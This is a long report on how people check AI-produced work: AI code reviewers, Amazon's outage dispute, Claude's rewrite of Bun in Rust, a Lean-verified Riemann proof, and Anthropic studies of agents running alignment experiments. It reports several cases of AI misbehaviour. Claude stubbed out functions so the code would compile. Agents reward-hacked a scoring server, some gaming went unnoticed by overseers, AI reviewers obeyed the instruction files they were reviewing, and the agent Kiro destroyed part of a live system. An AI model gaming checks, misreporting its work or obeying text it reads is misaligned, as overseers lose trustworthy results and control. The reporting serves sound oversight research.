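Anthropic uses an AI reviewer on nearly all of its own pull requests and began selling it in March 2026. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* explains that several agents search a change for bugs in parallel, check one another's findings to remove false alarms, and rank the rest by severity. The results appear as comments on the pull request, and a person still decides whether to approve it.

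The share of Anthropic's pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% after the company introduced its code review tool. The tool found issues in 84% of changes of more than 1,000 lines, with an average of 7.5 issues. Anthropic says its engineers mark fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect.

The rise from 16% to 54% measures comments, not prevented faults, and the tool wrote many of the comments itself. The rise does suggest that earlier human review was light, though some small changes need no comment. The figure for incorrect findings also depends on engineers marking them, since an engineer who ignores a bad suggestion leaves no record of disagreement.

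A review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25 on average. The team in the first section, with 800 changes a week, would pay $12,000 to $20,000 a week. Its engineers would also need time to read the findings.

*When AI builds itself* contains better evidence that AI review prevents harm. Anthropic looked back at the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot's website, and found that an automated review of every change would have caught roughly a third of them before they reached users. The checks in place at the time had missed these bugs, so the result measures what AI review would have added.

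Anthropic does not report how many bugs there were or how many false alarms the reviewer would have raised. Counting a bug as "caught" also assumes that an engineer would have acted on the warning. Anthropic presents the bugs as mistakes that its engineers missed in code they had written. Claude may be worse at finding mistakes in code that Claude wrote, because whatever led it to make a mistake could also lead it to overlook one. The retrospective does not cover this case, which is the more important one for a company whose AI writes most of its code.

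The programmer Armin Ronacher argues in *The Final Bottleneck* (February 2026) that if a machine reviews code as it writes it, the code has already passed the best available machine check before it reaches a person. The human reviewer is then left with only the faults that are hardest for an AI to detect.

Some of those faults may concern whether a change should exist at all. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, studied instruction files, which tell coding agents how to behave in a project, such as which commands to run or which folders never to touch. Ordinary tests cannot check whether such a rule is true or needed, yet one careless line can affect everything an agent later does in the project. In 2,870 pull requests that changed these files, 72% of the changes received no substantive review.

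The researchers then collected 1,912 concerns that human reviewers had raised about instruction files and that two people had checked for soundness. Three AI reviewers examined the same changes with access to the whole project. OpenCode raised 3.9% of the human concerns, Claude Code 3.2% and OpenAI's Codex 1.3%. Together they raised 6.9%. The missed concerns were often substantive, since pull request authors had acted on 71% of those that all three tools missed and whose outcome was known.

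In 98 cases, the human reviewer questioned whether a rule or file should exist. OpenCode and Claude Code each raised five of these concerns, and Codex raised one. Of 146 complaints that a rule was trivial or useless, Claude Code raised one, and OpenCode and Codex raised none. Yang and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers miss problems that call for judgement about what the project needs.

The failure appears broader than that. Five out of 98 is slightly better than OpenCode's and Claude Code's overall scores. On formatting, which should suit a machine, OpenCode raised two of the 76 human concerns and the other tools raised none. The scoring was also strict, because an AI reviewer got credit only for raising the same concern as the human, and a sound objection that no human had made did not count. A second human would not have raised all 1,912 concerns either. The study is good evidence that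 these tools cannot replace human reviewers of instruction files, but weaker evidence that they lack judgement in particular.

AI reviewers do much better on ordinary code. Yang and colleagues cite one benchmark in which single tools found 20% to 32% of the problems and four tools together found 41.5%, and another in which the best tool scored 73% to 77%. On a third benchmark, tools that found many of the problems also made about 19 wrong or useless comments for every good one. Anthropic's "roughly a third" falls within this wide range. The three tools that Yang and colleagues tested ran on models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, that newer ones have since replaced.

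An AI reviewer can load a project's instruction file as part of its own instructions. In several cases, the reviewer followed the rules in that file when it was supposed to judge them. Whoever controls the file can therefore influence the review. This weakness may persist even as models improve.

### Limiting incoming changes

If AI reviewers cannot yet replace people, a team can reduce what it asks people to read. Ronacher argues that once changes arrive faster than reviewers can handle them, a project can keep working only by slowing or refusing some. When he wrote, the open-source AI assistant OpenClaw had more than 2,500 open pull requests. Pull requests in a queue that long go out of date as the code around them changes, and contributors may lose interest in finishing them.

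Pi, an open-source coding agent project, automatically closes pull requests from anyone its maintainers do not already trust, and it sometimes pauses contributions. This protects reviewers' time, but newcomers can no longer earn trust by submitting good code. Newcomers may already be finding it harder to get code accepted. Rahman and colleagues cite a study of 294 projects that estimated the merge rate for one-time contributors had fallen 18% below what it would otherwise have been, though restrictions on who can contribute are only one possible reason.

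In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 66.5% of reviewers want an AI-written pull request to pass its tests before they look at it, 56.9% want a clear description, and 41.8% want evidence that a known person will maintain the code. Only 13.4% put such pull requests at the back of the queue. Some respondents suggested capping the number of open pull requests or requiring contributors to discuss an idea before submitting code for it.

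Agents can also write the tests and descriptions that reviewers ask for. These used to show that a contributor had put in some effort, but now they may show only that someone asked an agent for them. A conversation in which the contributor explains a design choice is harder to fake, but it takes up the reviewer's time. Written AI policies reflect the wish to have a human responsible for the work. Another study that Rahman and colleagues cite found such policies in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred GitHub projects. Of these policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted work and 74% required human involvement.

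For a company, limiting incoming changes has a different drawback. Its contributors are its own staff and their agents, so a limit leaves the agents idle for part of the day. Ronacher accepts this for as long as people remain accountable for what they ship. He thinks humans were always the bottleneck, and that producing code faster has only made this easier to see.

### Grading review by risk

A team can also approve routine changes using automated checks alone and reserve human review for high-risk ones. Half of the respondents in the survey by Wu and colleagues already require additional human review for high-risk changes. Practitioners quoted in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* expect selective human review to shorten waiting times, whereas requiring human review of every change lengthens them.

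*Governed AI-Assisted Engineering* (Kang, 2026) sets out a detailed review scheme for banks and other regulated firms. It sorts each task by whether a regulator requires human oversight, how close the code is to customers, whether the firm can undo the change, and how sensitive the data is. For a change to the rules for approving loans, a person approves the plan before the agent writes any code, and later approves the release. For a new screen in a mobile banking app, the agent builds and tests the change alone, and a person approves the release. An extra field in an internal log is released automatically and monitored afterwards.

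Kang, who works at a cloud consultancy, estimates that assigning changes to different levels of review would preserve 84% to 97% of the speed of coding with agents. The estimate comes from a model, not from a trial at a firm. Kang intends uncertain cases to get the strictest review, but the published procedure applies its rule for customer-facing code before it checks for uncertainty, so an uncertain change to a customer-facing system would get only the middle level.

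How well any such scheme works depends on the sorting. The team in the first section has 50 hours for its 800 weekly changes, enough to give 100 of them half an hour each. Suppose 16 of the 800 contain a serious fault, and a reviewer with half an hour catches 80% of the faults. If the sorting puts 12 of the 16 bad changes in front of a reviewer, the team stops about ten:

12 × 0.8 = 9.6

If the sorting is no better than chance, reviewers see only two of the bad changes and stop one or two of them.

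The size of a pull request is a poor guide to its risk. Anthropic describes a one-line change to a live service that looked routine but would have broken authentication. An AI reviewer flagged it as critical, and the engineer later admitted that they would not have caught it. A policy of merging short changes without human review would have let this one through, unless an AI reviewer read every change first.

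### Senior sign-off and the dispute at Amazon

Requiring a senior engineer's approval gives the decision to someone who knows the system well. This helps when no one can explain the code's intent, because an experienced engineer can often work out what a change is for and whether it belongs. But senior engineers' time is scarce. If they supplied 10 of the team's 50 review hours and had to approve all 800 changes, they would have 45 seconds for each.

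In March 2026, The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, citing the Financial Times, reported that after a series of outages on its shopping site, Amazon had begun requiring a senior engineer's sign-off for all AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers. A briefing note for an internal meeting had linked a "trend of incidents" to such changes. PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* reported that Amazon had laid off more than 30,000 people since October 2025, and quoted an employee who called the workload "untenable".

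Amazon denied that it had introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. It said that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. According to Fortune (2026), the Financial Times had seen two versions of the briefing document, and only the earlier one referred to AI-assisted changes. That supports the claim that someone at Amazon suspected AI-assisted changes, but it does not show that the sign-off rule took effect, so the episode is not evidence that senior sign-off works or fails.

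On Amazon's account, a rule about AI-written code would not have prevented the incident, because there was no AI-written change for a senior colleague to reject. An engineer had followed bad advice that an AI tool drew from an outdated internal wiki. An earlier outage, in December 2025, also began outside code review. According to Last Week in AWS, a newsletter about Amazon's cloud business, the company's coding agent Kiro tore down and rebuilt part of a live system. Amazon blamed an engineer's overly broad permissions. The Stack reports that the company then required peer review for access to production systems, without specifying who counts as a peer.

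## Two works too long to read: a software rewrite and a mathematical proof

A determined reviewer can read most pull requests in full, but in 2026 AI systems also produced works too long for anyone to read before deciding whether to accept them. In May, the engineer Jarred Sumner used Claude to translate Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript programs, from one programming language into another in 11 days. In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude, as 17 million lines of code. Sumner and Alpöge both work at Anthropic. Other people now rely on both works because of checks that do not involve reading them in full.

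### How long reading would take

Suppose a reviewer reads 400 lines an hour and works 2,000 hours a year. The original version of Bun had about 535,000 lines of code:

535,000 lines ÷ 400 lines an hour ≈ 1,340 hours

| | Lines | Reading time | Full-time equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bun's original code | 535,000 | 1,340 hours | 8 months |
| Riemann proof as released | 17 million | 42,500 hours | 21 years |
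| Shortened Riemann proof | 76,000 | 190 hours | 5 weeks |

The assumed rate of 400 lines an hour is probably too high, because the Google reviewers in the first section spent very roughly 40 minutes on changes of typically 24 lines. Proofs also take longer to read than ordinary code, because the reader has to see why each line follows from earlier ones. At 40 lines an hour, even the shortened proof would take one person almost a year to read.

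It was also unrealistic for people to read Bun's new code as Claude wrote it. At its fastest, Claude wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, so keeping up would have taken 195 people reading at once.

### How Sumner divided the work

Bun was originally written in Zig, which leaves it to programmers to release memory that the program no longer needs. Mistakes in doing this had caused repeated crashes and memory leaks. Rust, the new language, has a compiler that rejects many such mistakes before the program can run. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes the plan as a mechanical translation that kept Bun's structure and changed its behaviour as little as possible, so that the old code could serve as a reference. Bun's tests were written in a third language, TypeScript, so they could run unchanged on the new version.

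Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express common Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide. A second document recorded how long each piece of data must stay in memory. AI reviewers checked both documents, and Sumner read them over. Claude then translated three files as a trial before starting on all 1,448.

At the peak, about 64 copies of Claude worked at once. For each piece of work, one copy wrote the code, two others reviewed it and a fourth applied their corrections. The reviewers did not see the writer's reasoning and were instructed to assume the code was wrong. In one case, the new code passed a block of memory to another component, which would release it later, and then released the block itself. The code compiled and looked plausible, but it would have released the same memory twice. A reviewer caught the fault before the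 merge.

None of the code in the first full translation worked. The compiler found about 16,000 errors, which the agents divided among themselves to fix. They then got Bun's basic commands to run before working through the failing tests.

Sumner spent most of the 11 days watching this process, reading samples of its output and changing the agents' instructions when something went wrong. At one point, when told to get the code compiling, Claude replaced faulty functions with stubs, which compile but don't do the real work. Sumner told the AI reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it, and a few hours later the stubs stopped appearing.

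Sumner oversaw the process that wrote the code. Sumner understood that process well enough to notice a bad pattern and had the authority to change it. Correcting the instructions, instead of fixing one function by hand, could also prevent hundreds of similar faults. This approach works best on faults that recur, since a sample is likely to include some of them. It protects much less against a fault that occurs once in a million lines.

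### What the tests and the old program could confirm

On Linux, Bun's test suite contains about 60,000 tests that make nearly 1.4 million checks. When the new version first ran on the project's test servers, 972 test files failed, and two days later the number was down to 23. On 14 May, every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor that the project tests. Sumner confirmed that the tests were really running, tried some commands by hand and merged the change, which added just over a million lines. Sumner was not yet confident enough to release it as a new version.

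A test suite this large is strong evidence that the new Bun behaves like the old one in the situations the tests cover. The evidence is unusually good for AI-written code because most of the tests existed before the agents started, and Sumner says the agents skipped or deleted none of them. But a test records what someone once expected, which may differ from what is best. One test passed only if Bun gave an error message when reading a file with 25,000 levels of nesting. The Rust version needed less memory for each level and read the file successfully, so this improvement made the test fail.

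The old code provided a second check, because reviewers could compare each Rust file with its Zig original. Sumner read a lot of the code this way, and also checked that the AI reviewers were catching differences between the two versions. This comparison can reveal a mistranslation that no test covers, but it cannot show that the original was right, and a faithful translation copies any faults in the original.

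### What got through

By July, Sumner's team had fixed all 19 known regressions, things that had worked in the old version but broke in the new one. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently.

For example, Zig and Rust both have a command that checks whether a condition holds while the program runs. Zig evaluates the condition in every version of the program. The Rust command that Claude chose is left out of the version that users receive, along with anything inside it. In one place, the condition included a step that the program needed, so the debugging version worked but the released version sometimes failed to update a web page after the page's code changed.

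Side-by-side comparison is weakest against this kind of fault because the original line and its translation match. The method of translation and one of the main checks on it were therefore prone to miss the same faults. The AI reviewers were copies of the model that wrote the code, so they may also have shared its misunderstandings of Rust. The compiler and the tests were more independent of that model because they work in an entirely different way.

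A careful reader might have noticed another regression. The old Bun could store about 8.4 million long file names. The translation set one of the numbers behind this limit to 64, with a comment marking it as a placeholder until a later phase. Nobody replaced it, and the limit fell to 270,272, which some real projects exceeded. The lower limit also made it possible to trigger a counting error copied from the Zig code. No test included a project large enough to reveal either problem.

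Nineteen faults is a small number for a change of a million lines, but the figure includes only those someone had noticed. Sumner published it less than two months after the merge, before the first official Rust release. There is also no human translation of Bun for comparison. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year, and they would have made mistakes too.

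The team kept looking for faults after the merge. An automated tool fed Bun's parsers, the parts that read files, about 100 billion unusual inputs, which led to around 15 pull requests. Claude writes these fixes and people review them. Rust's protection has gaps, since about 4% of the new code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where the programmer must ensure some of the memory safety that the compiler normally checks.

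The new version has had heavy use because Claude Code has run on it since 17 June. Sumner reports that hardly anyone noticed the switch. Simon Willison (2026) inspected an installed copy of Claude Code and found the version number of the unreleased Bun inside. This supports Sumner's account of where the code is running but doesn't show how few problems users had. Anthropic has owned Bun since December 2025 and sells the model that did the work, and almost all the figures about the rewrite come from Sumner.

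### What critics said, and what a slower pace would allow

Opinions of the rewrite differ sharply. Willison praised it as a very sophisticated use of coding agents and singled out the trial runs and adversarial reviews. Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, recalls in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* that Sumner arrived in the Zig community with "beginner energy", taking on problems too early and producing mediocre engineering while learning a great deal. If he is right, Bun's memory faults may come partly from how its programmers used Zig, and changing the language addresses only part of the cause. Sumner does not blame Zig either, and attributes many of the faults to Bun's unusual mix of automatic and manual memory management. Whether the translation is sound depends on the tests and on what users find, not on either man's view of the cause.

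A slower rewrite would have given people a chance to read the code. Bun's new code arrived at an average of nearly 92,000 lines a day. To keep up, 29 people would each have had to read 400 lines an hour for eight hours a day.

If a company spread the same million lines over three and a half months, the average would fall to about 9,600 lines a day, or 24 hours of reading, which three people could manage. The company would have to pay those readers on top of the AI bill, which for Bun was about $165,000 at list prices. But it would still finish well under a year, which is how long Sumner thinks three engineers would have needed to do the rewrite by hand.

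### What a proof checker does

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. It states that all of the function's "non-trivial" zeros lie on a single line. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that this gives the best possible bound on how far the count of primes can stray from its expected value. Alpöge's method also proves the generalised version of the hypothesis, which covers a wider family of functions.

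Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check mathematical arguments, with a four-page note instead of a conventional paper. A machine-generated draft in ordinary mathematical prose ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*.

Lean has two main layers. A large outer layer expands what the author wrote, including shortcuts, into elementary logical steps. A small core program, the kernel, then checks that each step obeys the rules. If the outer layer makes a mistake, the kernel should reject the result, so a user needs to trust only the kernel, whether a person or an AI wrote the proof.

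De Moura's *Lean*, a presentation by the language's creator, uses odd numbers as a simple example. A number n is odd if n = 2k + 1 for some whole number k. A proof that 3 is odd uses k = 1, and the kernel confirms that 2 × 1 + 1 = 3. If the proof uses k = 2 instead, the sum is 5 and the kernel rejects it. To prove a claim about every number, the proof's author supplies an argument that works for any number, and the kernel checks the argument itself.

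The main difference between a proof checker and a test suite is that a valid proof covers every case. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide, graphs a quantity computed from the primes up to ten million, along with the limits that the hypothesis sets for it. The graph resembles a test because it covers many cases but cannot rule out an exception beyond that range. Bun's tests likewise cover only the cases that somebody thought of, and no test writer had thought of a project with more than 270,272 long file names.

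Proving the Bun rewrite correct would have been hard, because someone would first have to state exactly what Bun should do for every possible program on every kind of computer. They could not simply require it to match the old version, because the purpose of the rewrite was to stop some of what the old version did. Mathematicians, by contrast, had a precise statement of the Riemann hypothesis long before anyone had a proof.

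### What people still had to confirm

A kernel can only confirm that a proof establishes the statement in the file. If a file called "Riemann hypothesis" contained a statement about only the first million zeros, the kernel would accept a correct proof of it. A faulty definition would be harder to notice. If the zeta function were defined incorrectly, the statement could look right but concern a different function. People therefore have to read both the statement and the definitions it depends on.

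They also have to make sure that the proof makes no extra assumptions. Lean lets an author add axioms, which it accepts without proof, and one of these could amount to the conclusion. Its "sorry" command marks a step as unfinished and lets the rest of the proof continue as if the step were complete. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, by the software company noze, points out that a single command lists the axioms behind a theorem, so neither is hard to find. The company considers the faithfulness of the statement the harder problem, because an error there causes no visible failure.

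The kernel itself could also be faulty. Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat's Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean* (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, a bug in Lean's kernel briefly let through a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, another famous problem. An AI system that searches long enough for something the checker accepts could in principle stumble on such a bug. Several groups have therefore written their own checkers in different programming languages, so a proof that exploits a bug in one is unlikely to get past the others.

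OpenAI's recent results show that people can disagree about whether code matches a claim. In September, the company released a solution to a problem about fluid motion, with a Lean version and a written paper. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then found that the Lean version did not correspond to the paper (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, 2026). Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution. But anyone who read the paper to understand the machine-checked argument would have been studying a different argument.

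The dispute over OpenAI's proof about Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, is about whether the theorem matches a well-known prize problem. Five outside physicists examined the proof's roughly one million lines of Lean and confirmed that they corresponded to the first part of the problem, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. Peter Woit disagrees in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, arguing that the official problem description explicitly excludes the weaker kind of existence that OpenAI proved. Running the checker again cannot resolve this disagreement, because people who know the subject have to compare the formal theorem with the original problem.

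### How the Riemann proof was checked

The Lean and Mathlib communities announced on 21 November, a day after the release, that they had full confidence in the proof. Mathlib is the shared library of mathematics that Lean users have built. The communities' joint statement, which IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想* (2026) reprints in full, answers each possible objection.

The formal statement of the hypothesis came from Mathlib, so neither Alpöge nor Claude had written it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes its development. Specialists in Lean and number theory had vetted the statement. The community then put it in a separate file that used nothing from Alpöge's code. Two programs compared this statement with the theorem Alpöge had proved, and both found an exact match.

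Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. ENTER.CO reports in *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* that a rebuild on an isolated machine matched the export byte for byte, across more than 61.5 billion bytes. Several checkers then accepted this export. The export is plain data with no program to run, so malicious code hidden in the original files could not have interfered with the checkers.

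Independent checkers could still share a flaw if the logical rules they all implement were unsound. Two of them, con-leche and con-ron, address this, each with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false result, provided that set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, is consistent.

Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran a separate set of checks. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, lists four results:

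- All 175,187 files compiled.
- The five main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms.
- Lean's own kernel accepted every file.
- A separately written kernel called nanoda accepted all 1,484,729 definitions and intermediate results on which the theorems depend.

Rubinstein also searched the files for anything that could introduce an unproved assumption and explained why the five formal theorems mean what mathematicians take them to mean.

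Rubinstein used Claude Code to run these checks. Claude had helped to write the proof, but its opinion of the proof played no part in the result. The agent started programs that follow fixed rules, and Rubinstein published the scripts so that anyone could run them without Claude. Andrew Sutherland at MIT had reached the same verdict using nanoda, con-leche and a third checker, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). Sutherland also examined whether the theorem could be used to prove other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis. This guards against a faulty definition, because a theorem about the wrong function would probably not imply those statements.

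The evidence for the proof is therefore much stronger than the evidence for Bun. Anthropic has an interest in both results, but nobody has to rely on its figures for the proof, because anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the checks. Nanoda needed only about 28 minutes. The checks also reduced what people had to read from 17 million lines to a short statement and the definitions it uses, which experts had read before the proof existed.

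### Being sure without understanding

Bun's maintainers understand their new code fairly well because it follows the structure of the old code, but they cannot be sure that it is right. Mathematicians are in nearly the opposite position with the Riemann hypothesis. They are sure that it is true but do not yet understand why the proof works. ENTER.CO quotes Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, who called the proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" and added that no human understands it yet.

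Alpöge, the proof's author, chose the general approach and noticed that two ideas might combine, but writes that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". According to a footnote in the announcement, Alpöge is not an expert in the parts Claude worked out. Alpöge plans to study the argument and write it up properly.

People who understood the proof could do things that a checker cannot, though their understanding would not affect whether the theorem is true. They could tell which of the proof's ideas are new, which steps are essential and where else the method might work. They could also explain it to students, who would then be better placed to judge the next such proof.

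Rubinstein has begun writing a readable account of the argument, with help from Claude and two other AI tools. The 265-page second draft, dated 22 November, derives the hypothesis from one central inequality, then reduces that inequality to thirteen further claims, none of which it proves outright. The Lean code proves them, so a reader can follow the outline and trust the checker for the rest. This partial understanding already helps a mathematician see where the hard part is.

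The 76,000-line version, posted on 25 November, should help readers more because it is more than 200 times shorter than the original. Rubinstein's checks confirmed it too, though this added little certainty because several checkers had already accepted the long version. No one will spend 21 years reading 17 million lines, but a few specialists could work through 76,000 in months, even at a slow pace. The shorter code is still written for a machine, and Datta (2026), in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*, expects that turning it into ordinary mathematics may take a while.

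Mathematicians have previously come to understand a proof after a machine checked it. In 2020, the mathematician Peter Scholze asked Lean users to check a theorem because he still had doubts about its proof. According to a presentation from Lean (2026), the team verified and simplified the argument without fully understanding it, using Lean as a guide. Scholze later described Lean as an assistant for finding a way through the "thick jungle" of the proof. But Scholze had helped devise that argument and could explain what it was meant to do, whereas no one can yet do so for much of the Riemann proof.

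## AI agents that run alignment experiments

Lean's kernel either accepts a proof or rejects it, and each of Bun's tests either passes or fails. But an experiment in AI research usually produces a number, and people have to judge how meaningful it is. In two studies published in 2026, researchers at Anthropic gave teams of Claude agents a number to raise and let them choose the experiments. Both studies concerned alignment research, the work of making AI models behave as people intend. Mistakes in this research can be serious because a company may rely on it when deciding whether a model is safe to release.

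### Weak-to-strong supervision and its score

Companies train their models partly on human judgements of the models' answers, which works only while people can tell good answers from bad ones. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI imagined a future model that writes a million lines of code too complicated for any human to judge. They proposed an analogy that researchers could study without such a model, in which a small, weak model plays the human judge and a large, strong model plays the system the human supervises.

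The researchers first trained the weak model on correctly labelled examples, such as pairs of chat responses with the better one marked. The weak model then labelled new examples, with some mistakes, and the researchers trained the strong model on those labels. The strong model might learn to copy the mistakes. But it may already be able to distinguish better responses from worse ones, in which case even flawed labels can bring out that ability. For comparison, the researchers trained another copy of the strong model on correct labels and used its result as the ceiling.

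Their score, performance gap recovered (PGR), is the share of the distance between teacher and ceiling that the student covers:

PGR = (student − weak teacher) ÷ (ceiling − weak teacher)

Suppose the weak teacher picks the better response 60% of the time, the ceiling is 80%, and the student reaches 65%:

(65 − 60) ÷ (80 − 60) = 0.25

A student scores 0 if it matches its teacher, 1 if it matches the ceiling, and below 0 if it does worse than its teacher. A student with a high PGR can still make many mistakes. With these invented figures, a student with a PGR of 0.97 would choose correctly 79.4% of the time.

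In the original experiments, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap on language tasks when a model of roughly GPT-2's ability supplied the labels. It recovered nearly 80% when the researchers also reinforced its own confident answers during training. Results were much worse on predicting which ChatGPT responses people prefer, the task closest to real alignment training. Burns and colleagues warned that the analogy may make the problem look too easy. A strong model is trained on so much human writing that it may imitate human errors more easily than a small model's. That writing also contains many examples of human-level work but none of superhuman work.

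Calculating PGR requires correct labels, both to train the ceiling model and to score the student model. Researchers have these labels in an experiment like this one, but people supervising a model on work beyond their own ability would not.

### Nine agents and a scoring server

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) reports an experiment in which nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 worked on this problem. The student was an open model with four billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), and the teacher was about an eighth that size. Each agent had a separate workspace with the correct labels removed. It could post findings on a shared forum, copy other agents' code, and send its predictions to a remote server that returned a PGR.

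Two of the researchers had already spent seven days tuning four published methods on chat data, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents worked for five more days, or 800 agent-hours in total, and reached 0.97. Their work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

The agents had several advantages over the people. Two people working eight hours a day for a week put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. The people tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and started with the people's code. The agents could also submit as often as they liked, so some of their final score may reflect a lucky fit to one set of test questions. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the test set had in effect become practice material. These advantages probably don't explain the whole gap, because the best method also did well on data the agents had not practised on.

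Some of the agents' methods were simple. One trained the student on the half of the examples the teacher was most confident about, then on all of them. It scored 0.68, nearly three times the researchers' best. The researchers say that they could still understand the agents' methods, and that checking them took far less time than inventing them would have.

People did most of their work before the agents started. They chose the problem, which Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) concedes was unusually well suited to automation because it has a single objective measure of success. They also selected the models, built the datasets, removed patterns that would have given labels away, and set up the scoring server. Finally, they gave each agent a different and deliberately vague starting direction, such as reweighting the training data. Without these directions, the agents soon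 settled on similar ideas and reached a PGR almost three times the human baseline, well short of 0.97. More detailed guidance did not help. Agents made to follow a fixed sequence of planning, coding and testing did worse than agents free to organise their own work.

### Whether the methods worked elsewhere

The researchers then applied two of the agents' methods to new tasks, judging whether mathematics answers and code were correct. They could adjust a method's settings but not its design. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, and the code score was still about double the human baseline. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. It relied heavily on what the strong model could already do without training, and the strong model was much weaker at judging code.

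A trial on Anthropic's production infrastructure was less successful. The researchers used one of the top methods to train Claude Sonnet 4 on data about which responses people find helpful. The gain was 0.5 points, too small to distinguish from noise. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* focused on this failure. Anthropic's summary calls the tested method the agents' most effective, but the full report gives its earlier score as 0.78. The trial therefore provides little evidence about the method that scored 0.97. The researchers suspect that they got too weak a signal from the larger model, since they tried only one simple way of asking for its preferences.

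A high PGR on two small models did not predict how the method would perform in a real product, which anyone deciding whether to use it there needs to know. But one unsuccessful trial does not show that such methods fail at scale.

### Raising the score without solving the problem

The agents sometimes raised their score without getting any better at weak-to-strong supervision, which is called reward hacking. The researchers had put considerable effort into making the tests resistant to this, but the agents found several methods that none of the researchers had predicted, and found new ones after the researchers blocked those. The mathematics and coding data were so easy to exploit that the researchers let the agents optimise only on the chat data.

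Limiting submissions did little unless the limit was as severe as about ten in hundreds of hours of work. Under looser limits, the agents budgeted their submissions more carefully and kept gaming the score. Testing on withheld data did not always help either, because a shortcut that exploits a pattern in one dataset can also work on other data with the same pattern. Anthropic reports that the researchers detected and disqualified the offending entries, so the 0.97 does not depend on them. It concludes that people will have to inspect both the results and the methods of automated researchers.

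People can miss this behaviour even when they inspect a run. In *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, the alignment team at Arcadia Impact describes three projects. In each, a small group of Claude agents produced a couple of hundred pull requests in about 16 hours. After the first project, a researcher who knew the task well reported that all the agents had stayed focused and done valuable work. But the agents were also asked during the run what they were trying to do, and their recorded answers showed that some had spent part of their time gaming the score. The gaming was minor and did not spoil the result, but the team suspects that researchers who already believe a run went well will ask an AI to search the logs for evidence that it did.

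### Ten failures, five agents on each

The April study covered one problem, measured by one score. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a follow-up from August, covered ten alignment failures that researchers already know how to measure. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to retrain a small open model to misbehave less.

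An agent read earlier research, proposed a method and wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results. Another copy of Claude read the code and rejected methods that broke the rules, for example by training on the test data or copying answers from a stronger model. If the method passed, the agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one processor. A separate program then tested the model on three to five benchmarks, standard sets of test questions that the agents never saw.

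The researchers scored each method on each benchmark by the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. They combined these scores using a geometric mean, which multiplies them before taking a root, so an agent had to improve on every benchmark to score above zero. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would have an ordinary average of 60% but a geometric mean of zero.

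| Failure | What the small model did wrong | Safety gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploited a measure of the goal | 96% |
| Deception | Stated things it had shown it knew to be false | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeyed instructions hidden in data | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complied with disguised harmful requests | 67% |
| Social bias | Let a person's demographic group shape its writing | 60% |
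| Privacy violation | Revealed or used personal information wrongly | 57% |
| Power seeking | Took harmful actions for needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Made claims that its source did not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answered confidently without knowing | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gave in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a withheld benchmark. The researchers then ran Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI model generates conversations meant to provoke bad behaviour and a judge model scores the responses. The selected methods reduced the targeted behaviour in almost every comparison, including on models up to 4.7 times larger. This is better evidence than the April study provided, because an agent could not have prepared for conversations that did not yet exist.

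The researchers also paid 28 people with AI safety experience to propose methods for seven of the ten failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. But the people never saw their ideas' scores, so they could not improve them, whereas the agents learned from well over a hundred attempts on most failures. Picking the best of about 150 noisy scores also inflates the agents' result. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison.

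The size of the agents' lead depends on which results one compares. On deception, Anthropic reports that six people's ideas closed 20% of the gap on average, while the agents closed 85%. The agents' figure averages the best method from each of several runs, so it compares their best attempts with typical human ones. Claude's best method was only 20% better than the best human idea.

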